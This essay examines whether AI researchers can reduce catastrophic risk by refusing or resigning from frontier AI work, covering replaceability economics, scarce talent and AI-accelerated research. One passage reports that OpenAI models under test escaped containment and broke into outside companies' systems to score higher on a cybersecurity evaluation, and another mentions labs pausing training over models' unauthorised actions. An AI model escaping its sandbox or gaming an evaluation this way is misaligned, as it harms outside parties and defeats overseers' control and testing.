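# Individual conscience and institutional responsibility in preventing AI catastrophe

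## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) researchers can reduce the risk of a catastrophe by refusing dangerous work, and whether they should try. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Many of the people who take that chance seriously work at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Some of them think that a researcher who sees the danger should stop helping. Others reply that somebody else would do the work, or that companies and governments should be held responsible for the danger, regardless of what their employees believe is right.

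When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted an announcement asking his fellow researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or press now for "different conditions". He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Beatrice Nolan (2026) quoted his post in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, an article for *Fortune*.

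"It's happening anyway" is a prediction about what would happen if one person stopped. Someone who keeps their head down for that reason is also making a judgment about what a person may help to bring about. Companies or governments, rather than researchers, would have to grant most of the "different conditions". People who argue over Coxon's question often answer one part of it and believe they have answered the rest.

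### Three claims

The causal claim is that researchers' personal choices can lower catastrophic risk. It depends on the counterfactual effect of a choice, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A widely reported resignation has no counterfactual effect on the risk if the company still trains the same model on the same day with the same precautions. The effect also depends on whether the research and engineering a person does is capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, or safety work, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. A researcher who stops capabilities work deprives the project she fears of labour, but one who stops safety work may remove a safeguard and so raise the risk.

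The moral claim is that researchers are responsible for what they help to build. It concerns a researcher's part in an outcome, and many of its defenders see no need to show that the outcome would have been different without her.

The political claim is that stressing personal choice weakens the pressure on companies and states. This is also a claim about effects, but it concerns the effects of what campaigners, journalists and companies praise, whom they blame and where they spend their time. Someone who accepts it could still refuse dangerous work herself and object only to a campaign built around such refusals.

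A person can consistently accept any one of the causal, moral and political claims without accepting the other two. Suppose a frontier AI company asks three engineers to develop a method that would halve the cost of training its next model. Ana accepts only the causal claim. She believes that hardly anyone else could make the method work, so her refusal would delay the model by a year. But she doesn't think employees are responsible for what their employer does with lawful engineering work, and she sees no sign that stories about engineers distract legislators. Ben accepts only the moral claim. He expects the company to replace him within a week and finish on schedule, and he doubts that his refusal takes any pressure off the company. He refuses because he thinks he would share responsibility for any deaths the model caused. Chloe accepts only the political claim. She agrees with Ben about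 the schedule and with Ana about employees' responsibility, but she thinks that news coverage of brave engineers reduces the pressure on legislators to act.

Some moral theories do connect the two claims. For someone who judges actions purely by their consequences, the moral claim depends on the causal one: if Ben's refusal achieved nothing, it would not have been wrong for him to take the job. People who think that taking part can be wrong in itself deny this connection. Another common argument is that the engineer is not to blame because the company made the decision. This follows only if we also assume that responsibility comes in a fixed amount, so that a larger share for the company leaves a smaller one for the engineer.

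The political claim that an appeal to conscience draws attention away from the state needs separate evidence, and the first reactions to Coxon's post point in both directions. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had aimed his main appeal at other researchers and had proposed no legislation. She also noted that people on social media responded to the post by urging others to call their legislators, which suggests the the appeal did not draw their attention away from the state. These messages cover only a few days, so they are weak evidence either way.

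### Responsibility for past harm and for future harm

"Responsible" has two senses in the moral claim, and a 2026 incident illustrates them. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The person responsible for the break-in may not be the person responsible for making sure that the next test stays contained.

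Philosophers call responsibility for past harm backward-looking. It begins with accountability, which means that the person owes others an explanation of what she did. She is to blame if she contributed to the harm, acted freely and has no good excuse. The traditional excuses, which go back to Aristotle, are ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better. Someone who knows of a risk and takes it without justification is reckless, and someone who did not know of it but should have is negligent.

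A plea of ignorance already looks weak for people at frontier AI companies, because so many of them have described the danger themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in response to Coxon that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", as Nolan reported. A plea of compulsion is harder to judge. Engineers with other job offers are hardly forced to stay, but people inside the companies describe competition as close to force.

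Responsibility for preventing future harm, or forward-looking responsibility, is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen. The person who holds it need not have caused the danger. She need not remove it herself either, since a manager can discharge the duty by making sure that an engineer does the work. The usual grounds for assigning it are having the skill to prevent the harm and being well placed to use that skill. AI researchers are strong candidates on both grounds. Executives and regulators are too, though they tend to have less technical skill and more authority. But nobody can have a duty to prevent what she cannot influence at all, so the forward-looking moral claim depends on the causal claim. The backward-looking moral claim may not, and much of the philosophical argument is about whether it does.

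Resigning affects the two kinds of responsibility differently. A researcher who leaves stops contributing to the systems she fears, but her earlier work stays in them, and she gives up a position where she might have checked later work. After extinction, nobody would be left to hold anyone to account, so backward-looking responsibility for that outcome can matter only as something people consider before they act.

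### Conscience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* describes conscience broadly, as what makes people aware of their deeply held moral principles, moves them to act on these principles and leads them to judge themselves by them. In the dispute over AI, the word has the narrower meaning of acting on one's own moral judgement at some personal sacrifice. Coxon's departure fits this meaning because he left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, or become his to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

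A sacrifice of that kind is evidence that a person is sincere, but not that she is right. Conscience can lead people to opposite conclusions. One doctor refuses on grounds of conscience to perform abortions, while another performs them on the same grounds. Conscience can also be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, whose conscience torments him for helping Jim escape from slavery because he was raised in a society that regarded Jim as property.

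Conscience does not always lead people to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but he stayed. Both men may have been following their consciences. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents them as reaching opposite conclusions about the argument that a company which stops alone hands the lead to whoever is least worried.

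The comparison with medicine fails in one important respect. Doctors who refuse to perform a procedure usually want only to avoid taking part, not to stop their colleagues from performing it, so refusing achieves their aim. An AI researcher who refuses may also want to avoid taking part, but she generally cares most about preventing a catastrophe. Her refusal can fully satisfy her conscience without preventing one.

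### What a researcher can do

Besides carrying on as before, a researcher who thinks the work dangerous has five main options.

- She can decline a job at a frontier AI company. The employer may never learn why.
- She can leave quietly. The company loses her labour, and the public learns nothing.
- She can leave and speak, as Coxon did. Outsiders then hear a warning from someone who has seen the work, but she has no further say in it.
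- She can object from inside, by arguing with managers, by refusing a particular task or, like Hubinger, by describing the danger in public while keeping her job.
- She can act with colleagues. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for such choices in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaint, argument or protest (voice). Exit shows managers that something is wrong, but voice can show them what it is. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able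 to point out where it is failing.

Hirschman at first expected exit to weaken voice, so that people would complain less when they could easily leave. He qualified this view after the end of East Germany. In 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country drove others, who wanted to stay, into the streets to demand change. A researcher who resigns and publishes her reasons likewise uses exit and voice together. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, can keep people in an organisation long enough to try voice, but it can also keep employees silent, because managers may treat a complaint as disloyal.

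In a later essay, Hirschman recalled assuming that people generally lose nothing by exit, except where loyalty is present, while voice typically takes time, effort and sometimes money. After the American protests of 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, he came to see this reasoning as suited to normal times. The assumption about exit is also doubtful for AI researchers, since a large block of unvested shares can make leaving far more expensive than complaining.

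Peter Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, adds that the choice is "fundamentally ethical". He argues that resigning as a matter of conscience can be right, and so can staying and speaking. People who see market competition as the only way to improve institutions tend to overlook the option of staying and speaking.

### Why competition makes the question hard

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Two rival companies may both prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, a company can take the lead by racing, and if its rival races, slowing down means falling behind and facing the danger anyway. Both therefore race and end up with a result neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies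 in July 2026. Marks described the same pressure from inside, writing that companies keep building for commercial reasons and out of fear of "less responsible" competitors. The same problem arises between countries, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese companies as well as with each other.

The model assumes that winning is worth something. If the people running each company believed that a race would kill everyone, including the winners, they would gain nothing by racing ahead of a rival that had slowed, and each company would gladly slow down if it could be sure the other would too. The obstacle would then be mistrust, and reliable checks might remove much of it. Fudan University in Shanghai has described a proposal of this kind, in which frontier companies in several countries would suspend work at the same time, subject to verification, because a pause by one company alone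 would accomplish much less. Competition has not ruled out every pause. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, though OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

Competition further weakens the link between an individual researcher's choice and the outcome. Even if her refusal slows her own company, a rival may use the time to catch up. Catastrophic risk could then stay the same, or rise if the rival is more careless. Competition also gives her a moral-sounding reason to stay, which is that her employer is the most responsible company in the race and ought to win. Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic this way. Unlike an employee, a government could bind every company on its territory, but governments also compete with one another.

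## Replaceability: if one researcher refuses, will someone else do the work?

A common reason for staying in a dangerous job is that the employer would only hire someone else. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours reports hearing that so many people apply to AI companies that one person's slightly harmful work there makes no real difference. The organization advises people who want to do good with their careers and has spent more than a decade arguing about replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if one person declined it.

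For a researcher with an offer of capabilities work, the argument runs as follows.

1. If she refuses, someone else will do the work.
2. The replacement will do it about as well and about as soon.
3. Only differences in outcome matter when she decides.
4. So refusing achieves nothing, and she has no reason to refuse.

If the predictions about her replacement are true, they show only that her refusal won't change what the company builds. The engineer Ben accepted such predictions and still refused, because he rejects the principle that only outcomes matter. The predictions can also be partly true. If someone else would do only three quarters of her work, the remaining quarter still depends on her.

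### MacAskill's doctor and oil engineer

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out the academic version in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. As a doctor she would save ten lives a week. But many people want charity jobs, so if she declined, the charity would hire a slightly less efficient doctor who might save nine. Sophie's work as a doctor would therefore save only one extra life a week. Most of her donations from the higher-paid job would not happen without her, because whoever took that job in her place would probably give away very little.

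MacAskill then supposes that the lucrative job is at a petrochemical company. Somebody would fill the post anyway, so Sophie makes people worse off only if her work leads to more carbon dioxide than her replacement's would. He thinks this is unlikely, and that her work might even lead to less, since she cares about the climate and the typical petroleum engineer does not. On these assumptions, nobody loses and the people who receive her donations gain. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

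This is much narrower than the numbered argument. MacAskill refuses to extend it to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. He also gives Sophie a positive reason to take the job: she will donate money she earns. An AI engineer who cites replaceability and keeps her salary has no such reason.

His condition that Sophie do no more harm than her replacement is also harder to meet than he acknowledges. She does better than her replacement would at the charity because the charity chose the best doctor it could get. An oil company also chooses the best engineer it can get, and a better engineer presumably helps it produce more oil. Sophie could avoid this by deliberately doing the job badly, as Schindler did, but few people who use replaceability to justify working at an AI company plan to do that.

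The oil case does resemble AI in one way that supports MacAskill's argument. Carbon dioxide affects everyone, whoever emits it, and so would an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, whoever caused it. By contrast, a trader who speculates on wheat harms different people from those her replacement would have harmed, so some of the people she harms can complain that she in particular made them worse off.

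### How far employment falls when one worker withdraws

A worker who withdraws from a labour market is only partly replaced. Employers compete for the remaining workers, which raises the wage very slightly. The higher wage draws some new people into the field, but it also leads employers to hire fewer workers, so total employment still falls.

Elasticities measure how strong these responses are. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when the wage rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want when the wage rises by 1 percent. It is normally negative, so let *d* stand for its size without the minus sign. When one worker withdraws, employment falls by

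*d* / (*s* + *d*)

of a worker, and other people make up the rest.

In a field of 1,000 researchers where *s* is 2 and *d* is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the wage would bring in 20 more people and lead employers to cut 5 posts, closing a gap of 25. If one researcher withdraws, the gap is only 1, so the wage needs to rise by just a twenty-fifth of 1 percent. That rise brings in 0.8 of a worker and removes 0.2 of a post, so employment falls by 0.2 of a worker.

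Now suppose that outsiders find the field hard to enter, so that *s* is 0.2 while *d* stays at 0.5. The same 1 percent rise would bring in only 2 people and still remove 5 posts. Each refusal would therefore reduce employment by five sevenths of a worker, or about 0.7. All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI researchers.

The loss of a fifth of a worker per withdrawal is an average. Most withdrawals change no employer's plans, but occasionally one leads a company to drop a post. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* defends this use of averages against the objection that no firm notices a single person. If 1,000 workers together would change how many people firms hire, each has on average a thousandth of that effect.

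The same article considers how many jobs one more entrant adds in several occupations. Bankers and consultants can easily move to other industries, so one more entrant probably adds less than half a job. People who want charity work are slower to leave when pay falls, so one more of them adds perhaps between half a job and a whole one. A medical school with a fixed number of places trains no more doctors however many people apply. The formula is hard to use for anything more precise than these rough rankings, because economists have seldom measured elasticities for particular occupations. One study of the supply of nurses to a single hospital put the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, while another put it at 0.1.

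Some employers don't seem to have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which by his account hires everyone who is good enough. Demand is then extremely elastic, *d* / (*s* + *d*) approaches 1, and a refusal leaves the firm with one fewer worker. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that firms have to set the hiring bar somewhere and lower it as people leave a field, so the outcome is much closer to ordinary supply and demand. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested in the same discussion that one more person in an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job.

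Christiano's reply seems right for a whole industry over several years. Kuhn's picture may better fit a single company over a few months, which can be long enough to matter in AI.

80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as signs that talent is a substantial bottleneck. High pay is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a company that would pay almost anything to keep its headcount has a very small *d*, so a refusal mostly raises salaries and draws in researchers from elsewhere. Employment falls substantially only if the supply of new researchers responds even less to pay than the companies' demand does, which depends on how scarce capable researchers are.

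### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts workers as if they were all equally productive. Employers try to hire the best candidate, so the replacement is likely to be somewhat worse. Suppose a refusal reduces employment by 0.2 of a worker, and the people who make up the other 0.8 are 10 percent less productive than the refuser. The company then loses 28 percent of her output. It may recover some of that by asking existing staff to work longer hours.

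Comparing the labour market before a researcher withdraws with the market after everyone has adjusted leaves out the delay in between. The post may stand empty for months, and a new hire needs time to learn the work. Someone who thinks the last months before a dangerous system arrives are the most valuable for safety research will care about this delay even if the replacement is just as good. The delay is worth little if nobody uses the time, or if a rival uses it to catch up.

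The replacement usually leaves another job behind. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the comparison between a person and her replacement the Simple Analysis. He objects that somebody then fills the replacement's old post, somebody else fills that person's, and so on, which he calls the Iteration Effect. In AI, the effect of a refusal depends heavily on where the replacement comes from. If he comes from a rival frontier company, the rival loses some of what the employer gains. If he comes from a company that makes advertising software, the effect on catastrophic risk is the same as if he had been unemployed. If he comes from safety work, the refusal has pulled someone out of research that the refuser presumably wants more of.

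The effect of refusing also depends on what the researcher does next. If she turns down one frontier AI company and joins another, she has probably taken very little from the field as a whole. If she moves into safety work, she may do more good through that work than through her refusal. For many researchers, their choice of next job will matter more than the size of *d* / (*s* + *d*).

### Whether only the outcome matters

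Taking the job may still be wrong even if a replacement would do the work just as well and as quickly. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It is still wrong to shoot the victim yourself a moment earlier, even though he would have died anyway.

Most people accept that verdict, but the shooter intends a death and causes it alone, while an engineer is one of many people building something that she hopes will kill nobody. This difference matters to MacAskill, who holds that harm is easier to justify as an unintended side effect than when someone intends it. He also grants that integrity can give a person a strong reason to refuse, as in Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. MacAskill replies that many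 graduates have no deep commitment against the industries they might join, but this is not much help to an AI researcher who already believes that her work could kill everyone.

People who judge actions only by their results can also reject the argument, because taking a job has results besides the work itself. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists several that remain "even if you think you'd be 'replaced' anyway". The job can damage the reputation of the worker and of any movement she belongs to. Spending years with colleagues who are indifferent to the harm can change her character. Her example can also make such jobs more acceptable to other people, especially if she is well known and her choice is unusual. These effects are hard to measure and in many cases will be small.

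### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people that their direct impact in a job was typically near zero because somebody else would have done the work, and it used this claim in its defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In July 2015 it apologised for having presented "a misleadingly simple view" and for taking too long to correct it. The correction was mostly about how much replaceability reduces a person's impact. The true impact is smaller than it looks, but the size of the reduction is unclear, and someone in a very harmful job could still cause a lot of harm even if half of it would have happened anyway.

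80,000 Hours' later guidance on harmful work is stricter. It now says that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. It makes an exception for emergencies like Schindler's, and suggests as a rough threshold that the benefits should be about 100 times the harms. Its list of jobs that this guidance probably rules out includes weapons development, though it describes the list as guesswork.

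Capabilities work was hard to place in that scheme. The first version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, published in June 2023, called advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but said that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. 80,000 Hours said it was very unsure how its rule about harmful jobs applied.

The current version, which 80,000 Hours substantially rewrote in August 2024, is more guarded. 80,000 Hours now recommends avoiding research that makes models more powerful, and most business and support roles, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It still recommends many safety, security and policy roles. It also argues that the replaceability argument is not "that strong", for three reasons. First, someone who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, which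 is bad if the work is harmful. Second, more talent means more work gets done. Third, there is a strong common-sense case against doing harm yourself, even if someone else would have done it.

80,000 Hours adds, in the weakest part of its reply, that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. Christiano had already answered a similar point from Kuhn by arguing that not knowing how a labour market works is no reason to assume that one refusal means one worker fewer. The sensible default is that each refusal reduces the number of workers by somewhere between zero and one, as in the simple economic model.

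A footnote in the same guide gives a related argument that doesn't depend on anyone being replaced. An anonymous adviser noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher therefore adds only a six-thousandth to the field, but the skills and contacts she gains might help safety far more. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse unethical acts, but it doesn't say the reasoning is always wrong.

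Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has moved more of its attention to AI. Its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, citing AI progress that was faster than its author expected.

### The same discount applies to safety work

Replaceability reduces the good a person does in a job just as it reduces the harm. Sophie's ten lives a week became one. A researcher who takes a safety post at a frontier AI company can't claim all the good she does there if the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as capable. Similarly, when a safety researcher resigns, the company doesn't lose everything she contributed if it fills her place.

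If someone argues that capabilities work does no harm because others would do it anyway, they should also count safety work for less than its full value, unless the two labour markets differ. 80,000 Hours came to worry that it had put people off useful jobs by making the replaceability argument, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

Replaceability may well differ between job markets. 80,000 Hours describes some safety and security roles as very hard to fill, because they call for rare skills and a detailed understanding of the risks. If a post would otherwise stay empty, the person who takes it adds nearly all of its value. But a company also decides how many safety posts to pay for. If it funds twenty and has good applicants for all of them, one more applicant can contribute only by being better than the person she displaces. In safety work, being better may include being more willing to object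 to a dangerous release, so her contribution depends a good deal on the character of the person who would otherwise fill the post.

An applicant can get some idea of whether someone else would do the work if she refused. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2015 that applicants ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

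## Scarce talent: how much depends on a few researchers, and what automation changes

For a few researchers, the employer's honest answer might be that it has nobody else to hire. The scarcity argument is about them.

1. Very few people can do the work that most improves frontier models.
2. If one of them refuses, her employer can't find anyone as good for a long time.
3. So her refusal holds the work back far more than an ordinary employee's would.

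In the labour-market formula, this is the case in which higher pay brings hardly anyone new into the field. But the conclusion that losing a leading researcher slows the work applies only to her employer, and its rivals may not slow down at all. So it matters a great deal whether losing her hurts only the people she worked with or the whole field.

### When leading scientists die or lose their posts

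Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how much a field depends on its leading researchers, because scientists may leave a field that has already begun to decline. Early deaths are more informative, since most are unrelated to how the research is going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and stayed down. According to MIT News, the fall was sharper for those whose research overlapped more with the dead scientist's. A star therefore adds to her collaborators' output as well as producing her own papers, but on average they kept over nine tenths of that output after her death.

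A leading scientist's field recovered better from her death than her collaborators did. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2015), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Using an algorithm that groups articles by topic, they identified 3,076 small subfields around the papers these scientists had published in their last five years. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around papers by leading scientists who were still alive, matched by journal, year, and approximate number of authors and citations.

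After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer articles in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the articles before the death, the total rose by about 5 percent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew each year, and after five years the others' gain offset the collaborators' loss.

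Most of the extra articles came from scientists who had not worked in the subfield before, and an unusual number of them became highly cited. Hardly any of the stars had sat on funding panels or edited journals in their last five years, so they probably weren't blocking newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure in her own subfield. An eminent AI researcher who quits might likewise make room for people with different ideas, and the research could even go faster.

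Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields with a different structure, such as sciences that need expensive equipment and very large teams. Frontier AI needs both. A biologist could read a dead star scientist's papers and apply for the same grants, but someone who wants to take over a departed researcher's project at a frontier AI company has to get hired there first, because the methods are secret and the work needs the company's computers.

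The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few, and also examines the effects of wartime bombing of their buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and the damage lasted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Losing star scientists did the most harm, partly because departments then recruited weaker people.

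Waldinger found earlier, in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), that scientists who stayed in a department became no less productive when good colleagues lost their posts. The loss to a department seems to be mainly the people who leave and the recruits they would have attracted.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that US patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields of chemistry. An AI researcher who moves to a competitor resembles these émigrés, while one who gives up capabilities work altogether is closer to the scientists who died.

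### Discoveries that several people make at once

Even if the field permanently loses a researcher, someone else may make her discoveries a little later. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

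The list shows that many discoveries did not depend on one person, but not what share did, because Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases with more than one discoverer. Rediscovery can also take a long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and botanists rediscovered them only in 1900.

Delays in frontier AI have been much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept its method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published its method. DeepSeek might have taken longer if o1 hadn't shown that such a model was possible. Still, a researcher who had stopped OpenAI from building o1 would probably have delayed reasoning models by months rather than decades.

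### What companies pay, and what they lose when people leave

Frontier AI companies behave as though a few people are very hard to replace. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer, according to press reports, Meta hired the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke for about $250 million over four years.

These sums are better evidence of how much researchers matter to a company than of how much they matter to the field. Meta gains on OpenAI by hiring away its researchers even if they get no more done at Meta than they did before. And when a researcher quits for reasons of conscience, her company can use the same money to hire a replacement from a competitor, which then bears most of the loss.

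Some major advances have come from small groups. Eight people wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1 and a far longer list of others. If one of the 18 left, the core group would lose more than 5 percent of its members, and perhaps the only person who understood some part of the system. But contributor lists don't show how many other people could have done the same work.

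Companies have lost senior people without visibly slowing down. Between May and September 2024, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder John Schulman and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. It released the o1 preview that September and announced a stronger successor in December. Meta fared worse. By May 2025, according to *Business Insider*, 11 of the 14 researchers named on its first Llama paper had left, several for the French company Mistral. Llama 4, released that April, disappointed many developers, and Meta began making its enormous offers soon afterwards.

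These cases are only suggestive, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have done if Sutskever had stayed, or Meta if its first Llama team had remained intact. They fit the idea that a large company can absorb the loss of a few leaders more easily than the loss of most of a specialised team. They provide almost no evidence about what happens when researchers leave the field, because these researchers mostly kept working on AI elsewhere. Sutskever and Murati each founded a new AI company, and Schulman went to Anthropic.

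### How much of the research AI now does

All of this evidence comes from research done mostly by people, and by late 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that people did most of the work. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

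METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

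Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies may really differ, but their measures also differ, and DeepMind assessed itself, while METR is an outside group.

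*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is helping each researcher far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power, or compute, goes into training it and how efficiently the company's methods use that compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so this speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to around tenfold.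 Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Once he counts it, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

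*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is compute for research. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubled its research compute, twice the labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider restricting research compute. If he is right, control over chips gives more power to slow AI down than Cotra's figures suggest, and researchers' labour gives less.

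### Whether refusal loses its force

Some people expect refusal to become less effective as AI takes over the work, while others expect the few remaining humans to matter more than ever. Tadepalli's formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose a tenth of a company's researchers refuse to continue while its research compute stays the same.

If AI multiplies what each person gets done, the company loses a tenth of its labour whether the multiplier is two or ten, and progress slows by about 5.6 percent. With a multiplier of ten, a researcher who stays away for a month withholds as much work as she once would have in ten months.

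Now suppose that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do nine tenths of the labour and don't need people to direct them. The company then loses only a hundredth of its labour, and progress slows by about half a percent.

In late 2026 AI was still mostly helping people do more work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents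 could finish 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models).

Even now, when a researcher leaves, the agents she supervised stay at the company, and a colleague can supervise them. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day in its research organisation. That figure measures running time, which is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents did. But if the remaining staff can direct more agents without doing it much worse, the loss from her departure is smaller than 5.6 percent.

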